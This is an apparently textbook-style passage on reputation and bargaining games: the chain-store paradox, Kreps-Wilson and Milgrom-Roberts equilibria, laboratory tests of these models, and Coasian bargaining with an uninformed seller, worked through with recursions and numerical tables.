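Suppose first that everyone knows the incumbent is weak. In the last town, it has no later competitors to deter, so it would accommodate entry, and the last competitor enters. In the second-to-last town, fighting would lower its payoff by 1 and could not change what happens in the last town, so it accommodates there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the incumbent never fights.

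Selten called this a paradox because he found it more sensible for the chain to fight early and scare off the rest. Using Selten's numbers, Trockel shows that if the chain fights the first seven entrants and the next nine competitors then stay out, those nine towns alone bring it 45, compared with 40 from accommodating in all 20 towns.

Under backward induction, the chain store cannot build a reputation for fighting. Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even an entrant that has watched the chain store fight every earlier entrant must expect it to accommodate. They argue that this conclusion depends on the chain store being weak and on everyone knowing that it is weak, knowing that everyone else knows, and so on.

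### Solving from the last round

Kreps and Wilson drop this assumption. Before play begins, chance makes the incumbent strong with a small probability *p*₀ and weak otherwise, and only the incumbent sees the result. The public belief *p* is now the probability that the incumbent is strong.

Assume for now that the strong type always fights. If an entrant expects a fight with probability *f*, its payoff from entering is *b*(1 − *f*) + (*b* − 1)*f* = *b* − *f*. It therefore enters if *f* is below *b* and stays out if *f* is above *b*.

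With one round left, the weak type accommodates, so *f* = *p*. The entrant enters if *p* is below *b*. The weak type's continuation value is 0 if *p* is below *b* and *a* if *p* is above *b*. If *p* equals *b*, the entrant is indifferent, and the value can be anything from 0 to *a*.

Suppose a firm has entered with two rounds left. If the weak type accommodates, it reveals itself, the last entrant comes in, and the weak type gets 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 1 now but may keep the last entrant out. When *p* is above *b*, it fights for certain. The fight then reveals nothing about its type, so the belief stays above *b*, the last entrant stays out, and the weak type gets *a* − 1, which is positive.

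Suppose *p* is below *b*. If the weak type always fought, the belief would stay below *b* and the last entrant would enter anyway, so fighting would gain the weak type nothing. If it never fought, a fight would prove strength and keep the last entrant out, so the weak type would do better by fighting. It must therefore mix, which requires the last round to be worth exactly 1 to it after a fight. This happens only if the belief after a fight is exactly *b* and the last entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*.

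By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is *p* ÷ *f*. Setting this equal to *b* gives *f* = *p* ÷ *b*. The entrant with two rounds left enters if *f* is below *b*, so its cut-off for *p* is *b*².

The same steps work for every earlier round. Suppose that with *n* − 1 rounds left the cut-off is *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and that the rest of the game is worth 1 to the weak type at that belief. With *n* rounds left and a belief below *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the weak type mixes so that a fight raises the belief to *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Then *f* = *p* ÷ *b*ⁿ⁻¹, which is below *b* exactly when *p* is below *b*ⁿ. At this new cut-off, *b*ⁿ, the entrant again stays out with probability 1/*a*. If it does, the belief does not change, and the next entrant comes in because its cut-off is higher. So the weak type expects *a* × 1/*a* = 1, as the induction requires.

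The full equilibrium with *n* rounds left is:

- The entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ, enters if *p* is below it, and at exactly *b*ⁿ stays out with probability 1/*a*.
- The strong incumbent always fights.
- The weak incumbent accommodates in the last round. Earlier, it fights for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise with probability *p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) ÷ ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹).
- If the incumbent ever accommodates, the belief falls to 0 and stays there, and every later entrant comes in.

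The cut-off shrinks geometrically as *n* grows, so a tiny prior is enough to keep entrants out when many rounds remain. If *b* = 1/2 and the prior is one in a thousand, entrants stay out whenever at least ten rounds remain, because 1/1024 is below 1/1000. In a game of 100 rounds, the first 91 entrants stay out. As the number of rounds grows, the weak type's average payoff per round approaches *a* for any positive prior, but it is 0 if the prior is zero.

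### A prior of one in ten

The table uses *b* = 1/2, *a* = 3/2 and *p*₀ = 1/10. It follows a history in which every entrant with a positive probability of entering does so, and the incumbent fights each time. When four or more rounds remain, no firm enters, so the last two columns describe what would follow an unexpected entry.

| Rounds left | Belief | Cut-off | Entrant | Weak type's reply to entry | Belief after a fight |
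|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | 1/32 or less | stays out | fights | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/16 | stays out | fights with probability 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/8 | enters | fights with probability 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | stays out with probability 2/3 | fights with probability 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | stays out with probability 2/3 | accommodates | 1 |

With four rounds left, a weak incumbent would sometimes accommodate, but an entrant would still face a fight with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.125 = 0.8, so it stays out. With three rounds left, the probability of a fight falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4 and the expected payoff from entering is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the first entry occurs. The weak type then accommodates with probability 2/3. If it fights instead, the belief rises to 1/4, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out.

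If that entrant stays out, nobody learns anything, so the belief is still 1/4 in the last round. That is below the cut-off of 1/2, so the last entrant comes in.

In a game of 20 rounds, the weak type has the market to itself for the first 17 and earns an expected payoff of zero over the last three, for a total of 17 × 1.5 = 25.5. In Selten's original units the total is 91, compared with 40 under unravelling. The incumbent never has to fight during those 17 rounds, because entrants expect that it would probably fight them and stay out.

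### A tie that the previous round has to settle

At a cut-off the entrant is indifferent, so its own payoffs do not determine the probability *s* that it stays out. The position is worth *s* × *a* to the weak incumbent, which can be any number from 0 to *a*. In the round before, the weak incumbent has to be indifferent between accommodating, worth 0, and fighting, worth *s* × *a* − 1, so *s* = 1/*a*.

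An analyst working backwards reaches the cut-off before meeting this condition. As at the jump in the beer-quiche game, breaking the tie too early can leave the previous round without a stage fixed point. If the value at the cut-off were set to *a*, a fight that raised the belief to the cut-off would be worth *a* − 1, so the weak type would always fight, and then the belief would not rise. If the value were set to 0, such a fight would earn nothing afterwards, but a fight that raised the belief any further would earn at least *a*. The analyst therefore keeps the whole range of values and picks the value 1 one step later.

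Here the choice is the same whatever the belief was before the fight, so a single number per belief is enough. Kreps and Wilson call themselves lucky to have found an equilibrium with this property. The property fails if *a* is below 1, meaning that the gain from keeping out one entrant is smaller than the loss from a fight.

They state this without proof, but a game with *a* = 3/4 and *b* = 1/2 shows why. With two rounds left, the weak type never fights, since fighting loses 1 and could gain at most 3/4. Both remaining entrants therefore enter if *p* is below 1/2 and stay out if it is above. At exactly 1/2, the two rounds are worth *v*, which lies between 0 and 3/2 depending on how the indifferent entrants mix.

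Now suppose a firm enters with three rounds left and a belief of exactly 1/2. If the weak type sometimes accommodated, a fight would raise the belief above 1/2 and give the weak type a later payoff of 3/2, so it would prefer to fight every time. The weak type must therefore always fight. Fighting then leaves the belief at 1/2 and is worthwhile only if *v* is at least 1. Since a fight is certain, the entrant stays out at this belief.

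With four rounds left and a belief of 1/10, the weak type has to mix, by the same reasoning as before, so the rounds after a fight must be worth exactly 1. With three rounds left, beliefs below 1/2 are worth at most 3/4 and beliefs above 1/2 are worth 9/4, so the belief must be exactly 1/2. The next entrant then stays out, which brings 3/4, and the last two rounds must be worth the remaining 1/4. So *v* has to be 1/4 after this history and at least 1 after the other one, although both have a belief of 1/2 and two rounds left.

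The entrants can meet both requirements if they remember when the last fight took place. If it took place with four rounds left, the next-to-last entrant stays out with probability 1/3 and the last entrant enters. If it took place with three rounds left, the next-to-last entrant stays out for certain and the last entrant stays out with probability 1/3. In general, entrants have to look back over the last *m* rounds, where *m* is the smallest whole number such that *m* × *a* exceeds 1.

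Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the incumbent values a payoff one round later at a fraction β of the same payoff now. If β is above 1/*a*, only the entrants' mixing probabilities change. If β is between 1/(*a* + 1) and 1/*a*, the last rounds become complicated in the same way as when *a* is below 1. If β is below 1/(*a* + 1), the weak type would lose more from one fight than it would gain from keeping out all later entrants, so it accommodates at once.

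### One entrant or many

Kreps and Wilson state without proof that the equilibrium is the same if a single entrant plays every round. This is surprising, because an entrant who will play again might enter just to learn about the incumbent's type.

Entering to test the incumbent adds nothing to the entrant's expected payoff in the last round. Suppose two rounds are left and the belief *p* is below *b*. If the entrant enters, the incumbent accommodates with probability 1 − *p* ÷ *b*, and the entrant then earns *b* in the last round. If the incumbent fights, the belief rises to *b* and the last round is worth 0 to the entrant. The expected last-round payoff is therefore *b* − *p*, the same as if the entrant waits. Only the current round's expected payoff from entering, *b* − *p* ÷ *b*, matters to the decision. A one-time entrant would expect the same payoff, so the cut-off is again *b*².

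After accommodation the entrant strictly prefers to enter again, and after a fight it is indifferent, so entering again is a best choice either way. Seeing the chain store's response therefore has no value to the entrant, because information has value only if it can lead to a better decision. The same holds in longer games.

### An odd equilibrium, and beliefs that exclude it

So far we have assumed that the strong type always fights, but in some sequential equilibria it does not. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two rounds, *b* = 1/2 and *p*₀ = 2/3. In the equilibrium derived above, both entrants stay out. In another, the first entrant enters and both types of incumbent accommodate. The second entrant stays out if it has seen accommodation and enters if it has seen a fight.

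The entrants believe the incumbent is strong with probability 2/3 after accommodation, as Bayes' rule requires, and 1/4 after a fight, which never occurs in equilibrium. Given these beliefs, a strong incumbent gets *a* − 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it accommodates. Oddly, a fight makes the entrants think the incumbent is less likely to enjoy fighting.

To rule this out, Kreps and Wilson require plausible beliefs, meaning that replacing accommodations with fights in a history must not lower the belief that the incumbent is strong. The intuitive criterion also rejects the odd equilibrium. A weak incumbent gets *a* there and could get at most *a* − 1 by fighting. The second entrant would therefore have to attribute a fight to the strong type and stay out, and the strong type would then prefer to fight.

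With plausible beliefs, play along the equilibrium path is unique unless the prior equals one of the cut-offs. Off the path, more than one belief can be plausible. For example, if a weak incumbent has revealed itself and then fights, entrants may ignore the fight or raise their belief to the next cut-off.

Uniqueness follows mainly from a bound on the number of entries. An entrant comes in only if it expects a fight with probability at most *b*, so a fight multiplies the belief by at least 1/*b*. If the prior is above *b*ᵐ, *m* such fights would push the belief above 1, which is impossible. An incumbent that always fights therefore meets fewer than *m* entries, however many rounds the game has.

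### How much depends on the added doubt

Milgrom and Roberts independently reached similar conclusions with a model that makes the computation smoother. Every ordinary incumbent in their model loses by fighting, but the size of the loss varies continuously across types. Entrants differ in how much they could earn elsewhere. There is also a small chance that the incumbent mechanically fights every entrant, and possibly a small chance that it never fights.

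In equilibrium the incumbent fights if its cost of fighting is below a cut-off that depends on the number of markets left and on its reputation, which is the upper limit on its cost implied by its past fights. The cut-off at each stage solves a small fixed-point problem. Suppose the incumbent's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where 1 is the profit from an unshared market, and the entrants' payoffs from staying out are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where 1 is what an entrant earns if the incumbent accommodates. Suppose also that there is one mechanical fighter for every ten ordinary firms and that there is no discounting.

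With two markets left, suppose the incumbent fights if its cost is below *c*. After a fight, the last entrant knows that the incumbent is either mechanical or has a cost below *c*, so it expects another fight with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *c*). Given the spread of alternatives, the probability that it stays out is the same. An incumbent with a cost of exactly *c* must be indifferent between fighting and not fighting, so *c* = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *c*), which gives *c* ≈ 0.27.

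Almost every type in this model has a strict preference, so nobody needs to mix. The continuation values are continuous, so the recursion can store one number for each type and reputation, and each step has exactly one solution. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the sequential equilibrium is unique without imposing a condition such as plausible beliefs. As the probability of a mechanical type goes to zero, so does the probability that anyone sees a fight, but the deterrent effect of a fight need not vanish.

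Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that similar equilibria exist even when every entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs, and so knows that it is weak, but is unsure whether the other entrants know. The incumbent may then fight to keep its weakness from becoming common knowledge.

This sensitivity is the main objection to the approach. If a one-in-a-thousand uncertainty reverses the prediction, the choice of uncertainty matters more than the equilibrium analysis. Kreps and Wilson suspected, without a formal result, that a modeller could obtain almost any outcome by picking the right small uncertainty, and they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" to choose it.

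Trockel tries to obtain deterrence without private information. In the model, the chain decides how to respond to entry before the entrant moves, and the entrant does not see the decision. The entrant's information set contains two positions, and the entrant can believe that the chain has chosen to fight, so a sequential equilibrium with deterrence exists even though everyone knows the payoffs. Trockel argues that the new order of moves leaves the decision problem unchanged, since the chain's choice matters only if a firm enters. But in Selten's game the chain chooses after seeing the entry, when fighting in the last town would lower its payoff. The new order makes deterrence possible by letting the chain commit to fighting beforehand.

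### Doubts on both sides

Kreps and Wilson also study a single entrant that has a type of its own. A strong entrant gains from entering even if the incumbent fights, so it always enters. A weak one has the payoffs in the table. The public belief is now a pair, *p* for the incumbent and *q* for the entrant. Each weak player wants to pass for strong, and the first to back down reveals that it is weak. If the entrant stays out once, the game continues as in the one-sided case, which favors the incumbent. If the incumbent accommodates once, the entrant enters for the rest of the game.

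The exact solution in discrete rounds is extraordinarily tedious to write down, so the analysis uses very short rounds with proportionally small stakes. Let *r* be the time left. A weak incumbent loses 1 per unit of time while fighting and gains *a* × *r* if the entrant gives up, so it is indifferent between fighting and giving up when the entrant gives up at a rate of 1 ÷ (*a* × *r*). A weak entrant loses 1 − *b* per unit of time during a fight and gains *b* × *r* if the incumbent gives up, so the incumbent must give up at a rate of (1 − *b*) ÷ (*b* × *r*) to keep the entrant indifferent.

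While neither player gives up, both beliefs rise. A weak player who is certain that the opponent is strong gives up at once, so *p* and *q* have to reach 1 at the same moment. They must therefore move along the curve *q* = *p*ᶜ, where *c* = *b* ÷ ((1 − *b*) × *a*). If the priors are not on the curve, the weak type of one player gives up immediately with just enough probability to bring the beliefs onto it.

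With *a* = 3/2 and *b* = 1/2, the exponent is 2/3. If the prior probability of a strong incumbent is 1/8, the curve gives *q* = 1/4. If the prior probability of a strong entrant is 1/10, a weak entrant enters at the start with probability 1/3. Entry then occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 and raises *q* to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4. With probability 0.6 the entrant stays out from the start, and the weak incumbent earns *a* for the whole period.

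Otherwise a price war begins, and each weak player's expected payoff from then on is zero. The war ends by the time one eighth of the period remains, because every weak player has given up by then. Without the doubt about the entrant, the incumbent would have faced no entry until the last instant, so that doubt lowers a weak incumbent's expected payoff by 40%.

Such wars occur only when both players expect to play again. If many entrants share the same type but each plays only once, a weak first entrant gains little from bluffing and nearly always stays out. The weak incumbent fights the first few entries with substantial probability, which deters weak entrants from bluffing.

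### In the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the equilibrium with paid subjects, using a lending game with the same structure. A borrower meets eight bankers in turn. Each banker lends or refuses, and a borrower who gets a loan repays or defaults. Lending corresponds to staying out, and repaying to fighting. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but a known share earn more by repaying.

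Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which 33% of borrowers were of the repaying type. An ordinary borrower earned 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 without a loan. A banker earned 40 from a repaid loan, −100 from a default and 10 from refusing. Bankers should therefore lend if the probability of repayment exceeds 110 ÷ 140 = 11/14, which corresponds to *b*. Since 0.33 lies between (11/14)⁵, about 0.30, and (11/14)⁴, about 0.38, an ordinary borrower should always repay in rounds 1 to 3 and begin to default occasionally in round 4.

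Play roughly matched this prediction. Defaults became more frequent from round to round, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted, and some bankers lent to a borrower who had already defaulted. Camerer and Weigelt explained the excess repayment by a "homemade" prior. Bankers seemed to believe that about 17% of ordinary borrowers would behave like the repaying type. This raises the initial belief from 0.33 to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44 and moves the first defaults from round 4 to round 5.

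The estimate was close to 17% in sessions with 10% repaying types, in sessions with 33%, and in new sessions with none. Schmidt cautions, however, that each estimate uses only the first round with substantial defaulting.

Schmidt describes a sharper test that Neral and Ochs designed in 1992. They lowered the ordinary borrower's payoff from defaulting. In equilibrium the bankers should then lend less often, but the borrower's behaviour should not change, because it only has to keep the bankers indifferent. With the payoffs above, a banker at a cut-off lends with probability (150 − 60) ÷ (150 − 10) = 9/14. If defaulting paid only 100, the probability would be 40 ÷ 90 = 4/9. The data contradicted both predictions, and no homemade prior can reconcile the theory with them. The design also differed from the earlier one in having six rounds and one banker throughout, but in theory neither change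 affects the two predictions.

Experiments with the chain-store game itself also give mixed results. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) reports an eight-round version in which weak incumbents often fought early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong incumbents. But the paper rejects several of the equilibrium's more specific predictions.

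Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, varied the number of entrants between four and eight. Each group played the whole game four times, and a third of the incumbents were strong. A weak incumbent earned 300 if the entrant stayed out, 160 for accommodating and 70 for fighting, which makes *a* = 140 ÷ 90, or about 1.56. In a control experiment with a single round, weak incumbents fought only 8% of the time, so subjects did not simply enjoy fighting.

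Most subjects playing a weak incumbent against eight entrants accommodated the first one, although in theory they should always fight the first three. They also accommodated the first entrant more often than incumbents who faced only four, the opposite of the prediction. With practice they fought more, but after four repetitions about half still accommodated the first entrant. Weak incumbents also kept fighting until the next-to-last round, longer than the equilibrium allows. Some subjects accommodated every time and others nearly always fought, so the averages combine different ways of playing.

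More than 80% of entrants came in at the start of the four-entrant game, which Tingley and Walter compare with a predicted 36%. That benchmark seems wrong, because it is the mixing probability 1 − 1/*a*, which applies only at a cut-off. They predict that weak incumbents start to mix with five rounds left, which implies that the prior of 1/3 is below *b*⁴. By Kreps and Wilson's rule, the first of four entrants should therefore come in for certain. Entrants instead departed from equilibrium in the eight-entrant game, where the first four should stay out but most first entrants came in.

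The claim that one long-lived entrant behaves like a series of new ones also fails in the laboratory. Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, found that long-lived players challenge the incumbent significantly more often than one-time players do, in both chain-store and buyer-seller games. Incumbents' behaviour was more predictable than in equilibrium, so an entrant could learn something useful by testing the incumbent. An entrant that will play again can use that information itself, whereas a one-time entrant passes the benefit on to others.

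One way to bring theory and data closer is to let players expect mistakes. In Schmidt's model of the lending game, everyone believes that each move has a small chance of being replaced by a random one. A default therefore no longer proves the borrower's type, and a borrower with a strong reputation can survive one. Errors also complicate the recursion. Without them, the ordinary borrower's probability of repaying in any round rises with the belief until it reaches 1, then stays there. With them, the probability rises and falls, each earlier round adds two further kinds of mixing, and by the first of eight rounds there are 16 cases depending on the belief. Fitted to the data of Camerer and Weigelt and of Neral and Ochs, some of the modified models explain departures from the equilibrium well, but the amount of error or homemade belief they need differs between experimental designs.

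## Bargaining with a buyer whose valuation is unknown

The chain store had two types, so one probability described the public belief. A buyer's valuation can be anywhere in a continuous range, so a belief about it is a distribution over that range. In the standard bargaining game, one number still describes this distribution, because each refusal only cuts off its upper end.

*A Multistage Model of Bargaining* (Sobel and Takahashi, 1983) uses this game to study what a seller loses by being unable to commit to its prices. The seller has one item, which it values at 0. The buyer's type *k* is the item's value to the buyer. Chance draws *k* uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the buyer sees it. In each of *T* rounds the seller names a price *j*, and the buyer either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses. In round 1 a sale gives *j* to the seller and *k* − *j* to the buyer, and each round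 of delay multiplies both payoffs by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1. If the buyer refuses every offer, both get 0.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) points out that the same mathematics applies to a monopolist that sells a durable good to a very large population of buyers. The probability of a sale then becomes the share of the population that buys.

### Higher valuations accept earlier

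Suppose a buyer with valuation *k* is willing to accept the price *j*, and let *k′* be a higher valuation. Let *U*(*k*) be the expected payoff, from the next round onward, of a buyer with valuation *k* who refuses. After refusing, the buyer with valuation *k* could copy whatever a buyer with valuation *k′* would do. They would pay the same price at the same time, and their payoff would be lower by at most *k′* − *k* because they value the item less. So *U*(*k*) is at least *U*(*k′*) − (*k′* − *k*).

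Since the buyer with valuation *k* is willing to accept, *k* − *j* is at least *d* × *U*(*k*). Therefore

*k′* − *j* = (*k′* − *k*) + (*k* − *j*) ≥ (*k′* − *k*) + *d* × *U*(*k*) ≥ (1 − *d*)(*k′* − *k*) + *d* × *U*(*k′*)

The last expression is larger than *d* × *U*(*k′*), which the buyer with valuation *k′* would get by refusing, so that buyer accepts for certain. The result goes back to Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), *Infinite-Horizon Models of Bargaining with One-Sided Incomplete Information*. The proof makes no assumption about the prior, the number of rounds or the seller's strategy.

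Every price thus has a cut-off *w*. The buyer accepts if *k* is above *w* and refuses if it is below. If the seller believed that *k* was uniform between 0 and *v*, then after a refusal it believes that *k* is uniform between 0 and *w*.

Beliefs off the equilibrium path cause no difficulty in this game. The seller doesn't know the buyer's valuation, so its price cannot change the belief about that valuation. Some buyers would refuse any positive price, so a refusal always has positive probability and Bayes' rule always applies.

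### Two rounds

In the last round, the good sells at price *j* with probability (*v* − *j*) ÷ *v*, so the seller's expected revenue is *j*(*v* − *j*) ÷ *v*. The best price is *v*/2, which gives an expected revenue of *v*/4.

With two rounds left, suppose the seller wants the cut-off to be *w*. If the buyer refuses, the last price will be *w*/2. A buyer with valuation *w* must be indifferent between buying now at *j* and buying in the last round at *w*/2, so *w* − *j* = *d*(*w* − *w*/2), which gives *j* = (1 − *d*/2)*w*. The fixed-point problem for this stage reduces to this equation, which has exactly one solution *w* for each price *j*.

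The seller's expected profit is then

[(1 − *d*/2) × *w*(*v* − *w*) + *d* × *w*²/4] ÷ *v*

The first term comes from selling now and the second from selling in the last round. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *w* = (2 − *d*)*v* ÷ (4 − 3*d*).

For *d* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the cut-off is 1.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.846. The first price is 0.55 × 0.846 ≈ 0.465 and the second is about 0.423. The seller's expected profit is about 0.233. With only one round, the seller would charge 0.5 and expect a profit of 0.25.

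### Why the extra round hurts the seller

Suppose the seller could announce both prices in advance and stick to them. Call them *j*₁ and *j*₂. The buyer at the cut-off is indifferent if *j*₁ = (1 − *d*)*w* + *d* × *j*₂. The profit is *j*₁(1 − *w*) + *d* × *j*₂(*w* − *j*₂), and inserting *j*₁ turns this into

(1 − *d*) × *w*(1 − *w*) + *d* × *j*₂(1 − *j*₂)

This is a weighted average of the profits from single offers at the prices *w* and *j*₂. No single offer earns more than 1/4, so the seller does best with *w* = *j*₂ = 1/2, which also makes *j*₁ equal to 1/2. Nancy Stokey proved in 1979 that a seller that can commit never cuts its price, whatever the number of rounds, as *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) recounts.

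Without commitment, the seller cannot keep *j*₂ at 1/2. By the last round the buyers with the highest valuations have bought, and the best price for those who remain is *w*/2. A lower last price also reduces what the early buyers were willing to pay, but by then the seller has no reason to care. Buyers in round 1 foresee the lower price, and some wait for it. With *d* = 0.9, the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.130 + 0.9 × 0.244 ≈ 0.233.

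Charging 0.5 in round 1 anyway would not help the seller. Only buyers with valuations above 0.909 would accept, and the seller's expected profit would be 0.231. The seller's weakness benefits the buyer, whose expected payoff rises from 0.125 with one offer to about 0.151 with two.

The loss is greatest at *d* = 2/3, where the seller earns 2/9, or about 0.222. If *d* is close to 0, the second round hardly matters. If *d* is close to 1, the seller loses little by setting a price that every buyer rejects in round 1 and waiting for the last round, when no further price cut is possible.

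### Any number of rounds

With a uniform prior, a game with cut-off *v* is a copy of the game with cut-off 1 in which every amount is multiplied by *v*. The price with *n* rounds left is therefore *m*ₙ × *v* for some number *m*ₙ, and *m*₁ = 1/2. Let *A* = 1 − *d* + *d* × *m*ₙ₋₁. The same two steps as before give:

- price for a cut-off *w*: *j* = *A* × *w*
- best cut-off: *w* = *A* × *v* ÷ (2*A* − *d* × *m*ₙ₋₁)
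- next number in the recursion: *m*ₙ = *A*² ÷ (2*A* − *d* × *m*ₙ₋₁)

The seller's expected profit is always half the price it has just named, *m*ₙ × *v* ÷ 2, so the recursion has to carry only one number from round to round. The forward pass then starts from *v* = 1. For five rounds and *d* = 0.9 it gives:

| Rounds left | Belief: *k* is between 0 and | Price | Valuations that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
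| 5 | 1 | 0.385 | above 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.824 | 0.336 | 0.685 to 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.685 | 0.298 | 0.574 to 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.267 | 0.486 to 0.574 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.243 | 0.243 to 0.486 |

The seller's profit is now 0.193. A sale takes place with probability 0.757, compared with 0.5 for a single offer.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, runs an equivalent recursion for up to 200 rounds in less than a millisecond. With 200 rounds and *d* = 0.99, the opening price is 0.115 and the profit is 0.058, less than a quarter of the profit with commitment.

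### Deadlines and frequent offers

More rounds can mean a longer negotiation or more offers before the same deadline, and the two have different effects. Suppose that waiting from the first offer to the last loses a tenth of the value, however many offers fit in between. By the recursion, the seller earns 0.2327 with two offers, 0.2295 with three and 0.2275 with five. As the number of offers grows, its earnings approach 0.225, which is what it would earn by waiting for the deadline and making one offer there. The deadline partly commits the seller, because it can make no offers afterwards. *The Effect of a Finite Time Horizon in the Durable Good Monopoly* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2014) attributes the proof of this limit for uniform valuations to Güth and Ritzberger (1998).

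Without a deadline, the seller has little bargaining power when *d* is close to 1. As *n* grows, *m*ₙ approaches √(1 − *d*) × (1 − √(1 − *d*)) ÷ *d*, which is 0.240 for *d* = 0.9 and 0.091 for *d* = 0.99, and goes to zero as *d* approaches 1. Ronald Coase predicted this in 1972 for a monopolist who sells land and in effect competes with their own future offers.

Backward induction can still have a starting point in a game without a last round if the lowest valuation is above the seller's cost. Suppose valuations lie between 0.2 and 1. Once the seller believes the buyer's valuation is at most 0.4, the best single price is 0.2, which every remaining buyer accepts. Committing to future prices could not earn the seller more, so the seller offers 0.2 and the game ends. Backward induction can then start from that belief instead of from a final date.

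If the lowest valuation equals the cost, this end point is missing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, describes equilibria in which the seller cuts its price very slowly because, after any faster cut, buyers would expect the low Coase prices from then on. If the players are patient, the seller's profit can then be almost anything between 0 and the commitment level.

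Small changes to the game can also restore the seller's profit. If the buyer can leave for an alternative worth slightly more than zero, the seller charges the one-shot price and any buyer who refuses it leaves. The seller would never price below the lowest valuation still present, so a buyer with that valuation gains nothing by staying and should already have left. The same argument then applies to the next-lowest valuation.

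The equivalence with a durable-goods market also requires a large population. Berbeglia and colleagues consider four buyers with publicly known valuations of 100, 85, 80 and 50, two rounds and no discounting. The best single price is 80, which earns 240. With two rounds, the seller can earn 260 by charging 80 and then 50, with the buyers at 100 and 85 buying in the first round and the other two in the second. The first two do not wait, because if either did, three buyers would remain and the best last price would be 80 again. In a large population, one buyer's decision to wait would not change the next price.

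The Coase result also makes real bargaining delays hard to explain. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that, when the lowest valuation exceeds the cost, delays require either an outside limit on how often the seller can make offers or a large difference in patience. In a survey of the evidence, Wolitzky reports that strikes become more common and longer as uncertainty grows, as the theory suggests, but that laboratory experiments give little support to sequential equilibrium.

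### Two valuations instead of a continuum

Having fewer types brings back mixed strategies, so it does not make the game easier. Suppose the buyer's valuation is 200 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, with two rounds and *d* = 0.5. In the last round, the seller charges 200 if it believes the probability of a high valuation is above 1/2, and 100 if below.

Rawat solves a game with these valuations in which the seller may charge only 100 or 150 in round 1. A high-valuation buyer always accepts 150, so the seller expects 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 140. A seller free to name any price would do better. After a price between 150 and 200, the high-valuation buyer cannot always accept in equilibrium, because a refusal would then lead to a price of 100, which is worth waiting for. It cannot always refuse either. It accepts with probability 8/9, which brings the seller's belief that the valuation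 is high to 1/2 after a refusal. This probability is the same for every such price, so the seller charges 200 and expects 0.8 × 200 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 170.

After a price of 180, the buyer is indifferent only if the seller then drops the price to 100 with probability 0.4. After a price of 190, that probability must be 0.2. The belief is 1/2 in both cases, so the seller's next move depends on the last price as well as on the belief. Wolitzky gives this as the reason bargaining theory cannot require belief-based strategies. The problem does not arise with the uniform continuum, because only a buyer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, and that buyer has probability zero.

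### When the buyer makes offers

So far the buyer could only accept, which ended the game, or refuse. If the buyer can also make offers, an offer can signal the buyer's valuation, and Bayes' rule does not determine the seller's beliefs after an offer that has probability zero in equilibrium.

Suppose the valuation is 200 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and *d* = 0.9. The buyer makes an offer in round 1, and if the seller refuses it, the seller names the price in round 2. If the offer reveals nothing, the seller will charge 100 in round 2, so refusing is worth 90 to the seller. There is then an equilibrium in which both types offer 95 and the seller accepts. The seller would take any lower offer as proof of a high valuation, refuse it and charge 200. The same reasoning supports every common offer from 90 to 100. In another equilibrium, both types offer 0 and the seller refuses and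 charges 100. The intuitive criterion rules out none of these equilibria, because both types would like the seller to accept an offer between 90 and 100.

If the seller made both offers, it would charge 100 at once, and if the buyer made both, it would offer 0 and the seller would accept. Ausubel and colleagues show that the equilibrium is also unique when the buyer makes every offer in a game without a deadline. The multiple equilibria arise because both players make offers.

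Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found multiple equilibria in a two-round game where each side has two possible types. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) describe a "vast multiplicity" in the early models. One response was to restrict beliefs further. Grossman and Perry, in *Sequential Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, study alternating offers and find only one candidate equilibrium under a stricter concept. Buyers with high valuations accept the seller's offer, those in the middle make a counteroffer that the seller accepts, and those with low valuations make an offer that the seller refuses. But Ausubel and colleagues point out that no equilibrium of this kind exists when the players are patient enough. Two of them, Ausubel and Deneckere, propose a different refinement, under which the seller attributes unexpected offers to low-valuation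 buyers unless a high-valuation buyer would have had a reason to make them. With two types, it selects an equilibrium in which the buyer's offers reveal nothing about its valuation.

### Valuations that change

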